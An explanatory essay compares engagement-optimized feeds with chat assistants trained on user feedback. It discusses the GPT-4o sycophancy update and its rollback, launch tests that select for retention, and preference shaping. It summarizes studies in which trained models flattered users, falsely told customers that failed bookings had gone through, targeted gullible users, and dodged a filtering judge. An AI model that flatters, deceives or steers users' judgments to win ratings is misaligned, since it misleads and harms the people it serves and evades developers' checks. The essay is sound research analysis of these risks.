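# Applying recommender-system remedies to AI assistants trained on user feedback

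## How feeds and chat assistants learn from their users

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Recommender systems produce Facebook's feed and YouTube's home page. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT writes a new reply instead of choosing from existing items, but companies improve both kinds of product in much the same way. They show people something, record what people do next, and adjust the software to produce more of what users responded well to.

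Engagement means an action that a user takes on one item or reply, such as a click, a like, ten minutes of watching, or a thumbs-up under an answer. Retention means whether the user keeps coming back, which companies usually count in daily or monthly active users. Both are proxies, which are measurable signals that stand in for an outcome that is hard to measure. Here the outcome is whether users get what they came for, such as a correct answer about a tax form. A proxy can track the outcome well for years and then stop once a company optimizes heavily for it.

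### Hand-set weights and trained-in weights

A feed starts with predictions. For each candidate post, a statistical model estimates the chance that this particular user will click on it, comment on it, and so on. Engineers then combine the predictions into one score. *The Case for RL-Aligned Ranking in RecSys*, an essay from a newsletter on recommender engineering, gives a typical formula:

value = a × p(click) + b × p(engage) + c × p(return next day)

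Here a, b and c are numbers that a person chose. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weighted sum at the core of most feeds, often with hundreds of extra terms around it. The paper draws on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms.

In an invented example, a feed ranks two posts. A teasing headline has a 0.30 chance of a click, a 0.02 chance of a comment and a 0.50 chance that the user returns tomorrow. For a careful explainer, the chances are 0.12, 0.04 and 0.52. With weights of 1 for a click, 5 for a comment and 2 for a return, the headline scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.40 and the explainer scores 0.12 + 0.20 + 1.04 = 1.36, so the headline ranks first. If the weight for a return is raised from 2 to 6, the scores become 3.40 and 3.44, and the explainer ranks first without any retraining.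 An outsider with access could also look up how much weight a comment gets.

An assistant reaches its users after several rounds of training. Developers train a language model to predict text, fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and then apply reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that last stage for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates each reply, and the training procedure changes the model so that highly rated replies become more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and more. OpenAI has not published the blend, but a simple version would look just like a feed's formula:

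reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user approval + …

Many such signals come from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict a rating. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's chat characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes the usual method. People compare two replies and pick one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores to make σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) high, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the chosen reply. A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of about 73%.

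A feed computes its sum every time someone opens the app, whereas an assistant's developer computes the sum during training and uses it to alter billions of parameters. The finished model answers users without the sum, so an engineer can't simply turn down w₃ in the product. The developer can instead retrain the model, swap in an older one, or add written instructions that the model reads before each conversation (the system prompt). Adding instructions is quick but crude.

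Feeds could lose this advantage. *The Case for RL-Aligned Ranking in RecSys* calls the hand-written formula transparent and auditable, but urges recommender engineers to train their ranking models directly on the score it produces, as language-model developers do with theirs. A ranking model trained this way would carry some of the formula's weights inside it too.

### Four things "maximize" can mean

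People disagree about whether a company "maximizes engagement" partly because they mean different things by "maximizes". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can pursue a metric. The right-hand column of the table below adds the closest equivalent for an assistant.

| Level | In a feed | In an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content | Daily or weekly active users, subscriptions |
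| Holdback goal, over 6 to 12 months | Change in activity or quality, against a group that did not receive the new features | Change in return visits or well-being, against a group that stays on an older model |
| Launch test, over 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality | Change in thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage |
| Ranking function | Predicted click or predicted quality, for one user and one item | Reward signals, for one reply during training |

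A launch test is normally an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. In its account of how it reviewed ChatGPT updates in spring 2025, OpenAI describes offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety checks and small A/B tests. It doesn't mention a holdback comparison, so the assistant's entry in that row is a suggestion rather than known practice.

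The levels matter because a developer's denial that it optimizes for engagement can be true at one level and false at another. For example, a developer may truthfully report that no reward signal in training measures return visits, while the team that approves launches bases its decisions almost entirely on them.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

Platforms rank feeds because ranking brings people back. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that removed it. Cunningham and colleagues collect several in which a platform gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In 2020 tests lasting three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they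 viewed about 38% fewer posts a day.

These figures slightly overstate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the normal feed in each comparison also used quality scores and other terms, and the experiments compared that whole system with something much simpler. Still, the workshop participants agreed on the direction of the effect, and a company that depends on return visits would need a strong reason to ignore it.

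Engaging items are often poor ones, because a click records how good something looked before the person read it. This hardly matters for a joke or a photo, which mostly just needs to look good. But a factual claim can look better than it is. A publisher willing to lie can choose the most clickable headline, true or false, so it will usually get more clicks than an honest publisher, which has to choose from the true ones.

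An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they later report disliking it. Between 60% and 80% of the posts and links on the most-viewed lists Facebook published over 2021 and 2022 failed basic checks, such as having original content or an identifiable account behind them.

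Engagement and poor quality can be correlated among the posts people see even if they are unrelated in the full pool. If a platform demotes low-quality posts, a bad post reaches users only if its predicted engagement is very high, while a good one needs only a modest score. Some evidence seems to link engagement ranking with better quality, since chronological feeds in the 2020 experiments showed more material from untrustworthy sources than the normal ranking did, 70% more on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the quality terms in the normal ranking, which the chronological feed lacked. That explanation seems right, so we can infer little from the figure about engagement ranking on its own.

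In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking for clicks alone and began ranking for a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks dropped at first, but retention rose in the long term. Watch time is still a measure of engagement, but watching takes longer than clicking, and viewers leave a video with a misleading title within seconds. Workshop participants reported that elsewhere, too, long, effortful or deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, predict return visits better than quick ones.

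Nobody could estimate the size of the improvement with much confidence. Experiments precise enough to find the weights that maximize retention have to be large and long, so platforms can try only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but people who write long comments differ from people who don't in ways that are hard to correct for. YouTube could at least change its weights, watch the results for some months, and change them again.

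### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users complained that the assistant had become absurdly flattering. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, mentions a user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. OpenAI found that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

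Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to dampen the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published its explanation on May 2. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy.

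Invented numbers show how this can happen without anyone touching the primary signal. Say a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.25, the candid reply wins by 0.925 to 0.825. At a weight of 0.75 the flattering one wins by 1.275 to 1.175. The switch comes at exactly 0.5, and past that point training rewards flattery on every prompt where the trade-off looks like this. (OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and it did not publish tests that removed the changes one at a time. How much of the shift came from the thumbs is therefore unknown.)

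The review before launch could have stopped the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

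OpenAI's explanation is vague about how those users showed that they liked the model. It lists thumbs, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" as what its A/B tests measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give more detail, drawing on interviews they and their newspaper conducted with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI released HH even though the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had found it too eager to keep a conversation going and too lavish with praise.

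Retention was a factor in the decision, according to employees, most of whom the newspaper does not name. OpenAI also had other candidates and might have picked one of them under a different launch criterion, though nobody outside the company knows how sycophantic they were.

An OpenAI spokesperson defended the metric to the Times, saying that return visits show ChatGPT to be "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but people may also come back because the assistant flatters them, as HH's users seem to have done, and a count of return visits does not distinguish between these reasons.

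Because the weights were trained into the model, OpenAI had to choose between whole models in the rollback, whereas a feed's engineers could have lowered one weight and kept the rest. OpenAI restored a version from late March that it called GG. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, conceded that the last couple of updates, including GG, had all been too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept GG because it had gains in mathematics, science and coding that an older version lacked.

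OpenAI was also training on users' choices before the April update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had also raised daily active users. The full text, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), describes how ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and OpenAI trained on their picks, a method known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. Some staff warned that overusing the signal could make the model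 unsafe.

If that is accurate, the thumbs reward of April strengthened a tendency the model had already had for a year. OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, fits this reading better than its longer explanation in May. In the initial statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In May it made the more concrete promise to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

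OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after paying subscribers protested, and withdrew it again on February 13, 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* gives the official reason for the final withdrawal, declining traffic, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm but notes that the reported cases do not establish that chatbot use caused the harm in each. OpenAI says GPT-5, the next default model, cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds.

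### How A/B tests select for retention

Even if OpenAI had never trained ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, its launch process could still have made the model more flattering over time.

Any update to a language model has side effects. A change to how it handles code may also make it chattier or quicker to agree, and nobody can predict all such effects. The company tests the update on a sample of users and releases it if its metrics hold steady or improve. If those metrics include return visits, side effects that bring people back tend to survive, whatever the update was for. A more useful model brings people back, but so can one that praises users, asks a follow-up question after they already have an answer, or guesses confidently instead of saying "I don't know", and these behaviors are easier to achieve than greater usefulness. As in evolution, variation and selection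 can produce them without anyone intending it.

There is good reason to doubt that choosing which updates to release has had much effect so far, because each choice carries little information. Accepting or rejecting one update carries at most one bit, and choosing among five candidates carries about 2.3 bits. Reinforcement learning uses grades on thousands of replies, so it can build up complicated behaviour that a handful of yes-or-no decisions could not.

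However, selection can amplify existing tendencies, and a rough calculation suggests how fast. Assume that candidate updates vary in their effect on retention along a bell curve centred on zero, that the test measures this effect perfectly, and that flattery and retention have a correlation of 0.5 across candidates. A company that tests one candidate at a time and ships it only if retention rises will raise flattery by about 0.2 standard deviations per candidate tested. If it instead ships whichever of five candidates retains users best, flattery rises by 0.58 standard deviations per launch. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in the model's first year, and five such choices would add up to 2.9 standard deviations. Real tests are noisy and the correlation is a guess, so the true figure could be far smaller. Still, "weak" is a less clearly fair description of a policy that a company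 applies to every change for years than of a single decision.

Nie and colleagues state explicitly that engagement is the goal for Meta's characters, but note that a model can't be trained on it directly, because a week of user behaviour gives no gradient for adjusting the model's parameters. They trained on substitutes and used seven-day A/B tests to judge the results, typically with 10% of traffic on each version. Seven of the eight models they deployed after the public launch beat the baseline, and the best raised their measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. The team also used A/B tests to choose its training method, switching to a different reinforcement-learning method partway through because it gave better engagement.

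### What developers train on in 2026

Meta's report is also the most detailed public account of which user signals remain useful with real users, though it covers characters for entertainment and company, and a general assistant may differ. The team built models to predict whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. It kept two of these five signals, continuing and the thumbs-up, and used them only to help choose training examples. The selection procedure generates several replies to a prompt and keeps the best one if it scores high enough.

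The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies and judged which was more engaging. Nie and colleagues found the user data too noisy even after heavy filtering, and they call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question. Replacing users with trained annotators removes noise, but the goal is still engagement.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Schechner and colleagues reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Low's copy of the article, the company replied that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful, and that it balances feedback with expert review. Two months earlier, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT had circulated a goal of 5% more daily active users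 by the end of the year. Capping one reward signal does not address a company goal or a launch test.

Little public information has appeared since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 state that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow, which could mean that the feedback served as a reward signal or that designers read complaints. In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that a new default model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. This use of feedback has less obvious risk because users pointed to where the model had gone wrong, and their approval did not decide what counted as right.

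Researchers are looking for signals other than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Only 1–3% of users ever give these ratings, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which makes the raters a small and probably unusual group. The study instead tests mouse movements and eye tracking on 1,336 question-and-answer exchanges with 59 paid participants. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) draws on the user's next message. In its example, a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method estimates how the model would have answered if it had seen the complaint beforehand, and trains the model towards that answer. A complaint carries far more information than a thumbs-down, but it still reflects what the user noticed and minded, and users seldom complain that an assistant agreed with them too readily.

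Recommender engineers have developed four remedies for such problems. Survey labels come from asking a sample of users about an item or a reply, so the system can learn from stated preferences as well as behaviour. Limits on optimization restrict how far training can move a model from its starting point to raise a score, often through a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities diverge from the original's. A long-term holdout keeps a random group of users off new changes for months or years so the company can measure their combined effect. An outside audit gives people who do not work for the company enough access to check what its signals reward.

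## How conversation can change the judgments an assistant is trained on

A feed can only show items that already exist. If nobody has posted a video arguing that a particular woman was right to quit her job last Tuesday, the feed can't show her one. An assistant can write that argument in a few seconds, using details she mentioned in March, and can answer any doubts she raises. If she then clicks thumbs-up, the developer may train the next version on her click.

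By the time a user rates a reply, she may have spent twenty minutes talking with the assistant. She may rate the reply highly because it meets the standard she had before the conversation, or because the conversation changed her standard. The second case is preference shaping, which means changing what a user wants or believes, and therefore the feedback she later gives. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards a high rating regardless of the reason for it.

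Some influence on users' judgments is welcome. A tutor who gets a bored teenager to enjoy geometry also raises the teenager's future ratings of geometry lessons. A developer therefore can't forbid all such influence, and has to decide which changes are acceptable and then find a training signal that rewards only those.

### Ten sessions with one user

In an invented example, a user consults an assistant ten times about a quarrel with his brother. He gives honest replies, which include some criticism of him, an approval score of 0.6 each time. If the assistant instead spends the first session trying to convince him that his family has always envied him, he finds this overdone and gives it 0.4. But he comes to believe it, and he gives 0.9 to the replies that build on it in each of the other nine sessions.

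Honest replies: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0

Shaping replies: 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5

If the developer trains on the current session's rating alone, honesty scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4. If the developer trains on the total over ten sessions, shaping scores much higher, and it already leads by 1.3 to 1.2 after two. Giving later sessions less weight helps only if the discount is very steep. If each session counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, shaping still scores higher for any fraction above roughly 0.4.

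Recommender engineers learned to distrust short-term signals, as YouTube did when it stopped ranking videos by clicks alone. That lesson holds when the harm eventually shows up in the metric, as it does when annoyed viewers leave. But if conversations with an assistant lead a user to stop minding a harm, that harm never shows up in the metric.

Long-term figures are therefore safer as a check than as a reward. If a developer trains on something else and looks at long-term figures only for a few finished models, there is far less pressure on the model to shape users' judgments, just as launch decisions influence a model less than training does. The check also has to include a measure that the model can't inflate by shaping those judgments. Total approval isn't enough, because a model that shapes judgments would score highest on it. Whether the brothers are still speaking would be more informative,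 and so would the opinion of someone who has read the advice but never talked with the assistant.

Training on single sessions can still reward flattery if an earlier session has already persuaded the user. Suppose a persuaded user would rate a flattering reply 0.9 and an honest one only 0.3. From the second session on, even training that counts only the immediate rating favours the flattering reply. A developer who collects ratings from existing users will get some from people whose judgments an earlier model has already changed.

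### A simulated feed that moves its users

The same arithmetic applies to feeds, where researchers first worked it out. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences change in response to what a recommender shows them. A list of numbers u describes a user's preferences, and another list x describes an item. The user's engagement with the item is uᵀx, which is large when the two lists match. After each round, the simulated users shift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, while partly keeping their current ones.

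The researchers made users in some regions of preference space choose more predictably than others, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users there. They then compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximized engagement at each step, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize it over the long run. They scored each user's choices against the user's preferences at that moment, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a feed that picked items at random.

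| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender is worse than the short-sighted one when judged by users' initial preferences, even though the short-sighted one also shifted those preferences somewhat. An engagement dashboard would still show the long-horizon recommender as a clear improvement, because it records only the first column.

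For the bottom row, the researchers added the other two scores to the training objective, so high values in those columns are expected. The drop in engagement is more informative. This version got about 30% less engagement than the unrestrained one. The approach also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users estimated from past clicks, without direct access to the simulated users' internal states.

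Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these results come from a simulated environment designed to reward steering. The results show that ordinary engagement training can produce a steering strategy, but not how often such a strategy would work in real feeds.

### Whose preferences should count

One possible fix, scoring a recommender by people's initial preferences, works in the ten-session example. If the user's original self would have kept giving the envy story 0.4, shaping scores 4.0 and honesty 6.0. But it is just as easy to specify other choices, such as scoring by his later preferences. The table assumes that after his change of mind he would give 0.9 to all ten shaping replies, including the first.

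| Whose judgment counts | Honest replies | Shaping replies |
|---|---|---|
| The user as he is at each session | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| The user as he ends up | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| The user as he began | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| The user now, for the current session only | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In standard reinforcement learning, one fixed function R gives the reward for each action. They replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. In this notation, the first row of the table is the sum of R_θₜ over all sessions t. The second row uses the final θ for every session, and the third uses the initial θ.

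In the paper's own, starker example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and showing him one gives a reward of −100. It also turns him into a believer, who values each further one at +100. Under the first row's rule, an assistant with more than two steps left does best by converting Bob and keeping him converted. A theorem in the paper extends this result to a simple class of cases, in which there are two possible states of mind and the change between them is predictable and one-way. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon the best strategy always causes the change. The initial penalty stops mattering because it occurs only once.

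Designers of existing methods have chosen among the rows of this table, mostly without discussing the choice. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks correspond to the first row, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. The usual training of language models on human comparisons resembles the second, since people judge a reply after reading it, when it has already affected them. Carroll and colleagues consider this row even more dangerous than the first, because it gives no weight to the person's earlier judgments. Learning a reward model once and then optimizing against it for a long time resembles the third.

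The approach in the third row can do harm when the initial preferences are bad. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial preferences would encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he might otherwise have come to question. The approach can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to become a poet, even an unhappy one. An assistant that serves this ambition helps him become a poet and keeps encouraging him even after learning that he hates it, because his earlier self would have approved.

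There is also no neutral way to choose between the earlier and the later self. Suppose that Bob dislikes exercise, and an assistant nags him into running, which he comes to love. His ratings could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy theory case, −100 once and +100 from then on, yet most people would now side with the later Bob. We judge the two cases differently because of our opinions of conspiracy theories and running, which are not in the ratings.

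Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each fails in some way. Using the preferences a person would have had without the assistant rules out helping anyone develop further than they would have alone. If the developer privileges one set of preferences, the developer has made the moral choice. The most cautious objective permits a strategy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no assistant. In the ten-session example, that might rule out both kinds of reply, if the man who now believes his family is envious would prefer no assistant to an honest one.

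These toy cases show only that each rule can go wrong. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it, and the paper suggests that assistants might be able to make similarly acceptable compromises. A developer still has to choose a rule, and leaving the code unchanged means choosing whichever rule the existing method follows.

### Training on simulated users

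Theory doesn't establish whether a language model would actually find these strategies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. The model talked with users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

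They built four settings in which a bad reply could please the user:

- In therapy conversations, a user wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as gambling or drinking.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see.
- In advice conversations, an undecided user was considering something harmful, and would rate later replies more highly after trying it.
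- In political conversations, the user's question gave away an opinion.

Bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model praised a gambler's plan to sell medication from the pharmacy where she worked, and it told customers that failed bookings had gone through. In the advice setting, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful choice. This setting is the closest to the ten-session example, because the model changed what the user did and received higher ratings afterwards.

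Most real users would not reward a therapist for endorsing theft, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only users whose background notes described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot would rate harmful encouragement highly. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

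The model could target susceptible users even when its notes didn't call them "gullible". In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned that people who liked red would reward bad advice. In another, users opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the rest.

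Two standard safeguards gave mixed results. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so it is arguably worse than doing nothing for a company that relies on those tests. The tests were already poor at detecting the harm, since the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model.

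The second safeguard was a judge, another language model that removed harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk customers out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. That is harder to catch because a remark about the weather is harmless in most conversations.

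No real person took part, and the researchers concede that some of the set-up is artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. They call what they found "feedback gaming" because the model mostly exploited flaws in how users rate and left their underlying preferences alone. That description seems right for three of the four settings. The experiment also did not confirm the fear about long horizons. Training over up to ten steps did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two, although the training was unstable and may have been too weak to find longer strategies. The targeting result is the most worrying because targeting can emerge with very few susceptible users and standard tests missed it.

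### What happens with real people

The clearest human evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse a user's actions, and found that the models did so 50% more than people do. They also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer otherwise in 51% of cases.

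Two experiments followed, with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people read about an imaginary dispute and saw either a sycophantic reply or one that matched the human consensus. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be sycophantic or not. After the live chat, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imaginary dispute, at two points for being in the right and one and a half for willingness to repair.

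Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality in both experiments, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. So within a single session, the conversation changed a judgment and earned a better rating. The experiments don't show whether the changed judgment caused the better rating, because people may enjoy agreement whether or not it persuades them. And because the experiments compare two chatbots with each other, some of the difference in judgment could come from the franker one making people less certain, which is also an influence, though a more welcome one.

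For training, the 9% matters more than the reason behind it. In the ten-session example, shaping the user's judgment lowered the assistant's ratings at first, which protected a developer who trained on current ratings. Here, flattery scored higher immediately, so short-horizon training would favour it too. Limiting the horizon protects only against strategies that take time to raise ratings.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, rather than laboratory conversations on topics researchers had chosen. Both lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A version of Claude read each conversation and rated its potential to disempower the user in three ways: distorting beliefs about reality, taking over the user's value judgments, or taking over decisions that should express the user's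 values. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development. An average across all conversations obscures this difference because about 40% of them are about programming.

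These conversations developed much like the example of the quarrelling brothers, except that the user led at least as much as the assistant, so "manipulation" is a poor word for much of what happened. When beliefs became distorted, the user typically asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user then made a larger claim based on it. In most groups of such conversations, the problem grew as the exchange went on.

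Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had left feedback. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received thumbs-up at an above-average rate. This is a correlation among people who chose to leave feedback, and the researchers note that it may partly reflect a real and lasting wish to hand over decisions. Replacing users' ratings with those of a reward model would not entirely remove the problem, because a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer on invented test prompts.

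The study found mixed evidence on whether people would correct their ratings later. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and came back upset, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But most of the users who had acted on a false belief that Claude had endorsed still held it, and some thanked Claude. A follow-up question a month later could detect regret about a message, but users who still held a false belief would probably say they were satisfied.

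### Memory and the mix of users

The 2% experiment depended on the model having information that distinguished users, and commercial assistants increasingly keep such information. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and tested how models behaved with and without this context. Models tended to be more agreeable with it, and a stored profile summarizing the user had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also moved towards the user's viewpoint, but only when they could infer it from the context.

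The study is small, with 38 people, and it concerns what memory does to a finished assistant, since the models weren't trained on those people's ratings. Some models also became more agreeable when the added material was synthetic and came from no user, which suggests that a long, chatty context has an effect of its own. An auditor could separate this effect from that of knowing the user by giving the assistant a profile that doesn't fit the person asking. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes this test in its design. If agreement rises as much with the wrong profile as with the right one, knowledge of the user isn't the cause. In either case, a developer who tests an assistant only in fresh conversations will underestimate how agreeable it is with regular users.

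Feedback can also drift because the people giving it change, even if nobody changes their mind. If an assistant's answers lean one way politically, users who dislike the lean may leave, and the remaining ratings will favour more of it. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) started from an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the assistant Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with one model in each pair learning from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience.

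Afterwards the researchers asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ sharply. The two models' answers differed on 12% to 41% of the questions, depending on the model family, and in every family the differences leaned, on average, toward the views of each model's audience. Gentler training reduced the share of differing answers to 3% or 4% in the two families where the researchers tried it. The 90/10 split is far more extreme than anything they claim for today's market, and they describe it as a stress test. Their final step is a simulation in which models and audiences push each other further apart over time, and it assumes that users notice such differences and switch models because of them.

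Pooling feedback across audiences looks promising for keeping separate models from diverging, but an assistant with a memory can still adapt to each user within a single model. In a small test with a single model, disagreement within the pair fell from 31.9% with separate feedback to 3.8% with fully shared feedback. But when Törnberg and colleagues trained one model on balanced feedback that stated each user's party, a version of Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while a smaller Qwen model barely did so. The model that targeted 2% of its users had also learned from everyone's feedback.

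### Feeds shape people too

A sceptic could reply that none of this is special to assistants, since feeds also change their users. The 2022 simulation of a recommender that steers people contains no conversation, and Carroll and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to the content people saw affected their behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. The chronological-feed experiments at Facebook, Instagram and Twitter do little to settle whether feeds change what people want, because the results described earlier concern time spent and posts viewed, and a person can spend less time on an app while still wanting the same things.

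The sceptic is right about the incentive. A reward that adds up ratings over time will favour changing the rater whenever the change gains more in later ratings than it loses in earlier ones, whether the system selects posts or writes replies.

An assistant has much greater means of changing a person's judgments than a feed does. A feed can influence someone only through existing posts and can't respond when the person objects, whereas an assistant can write whatever is needed to persuade them further. It also writes for one reader, so other people are less likely to see a bad reply and complain, as they might with a popular post.

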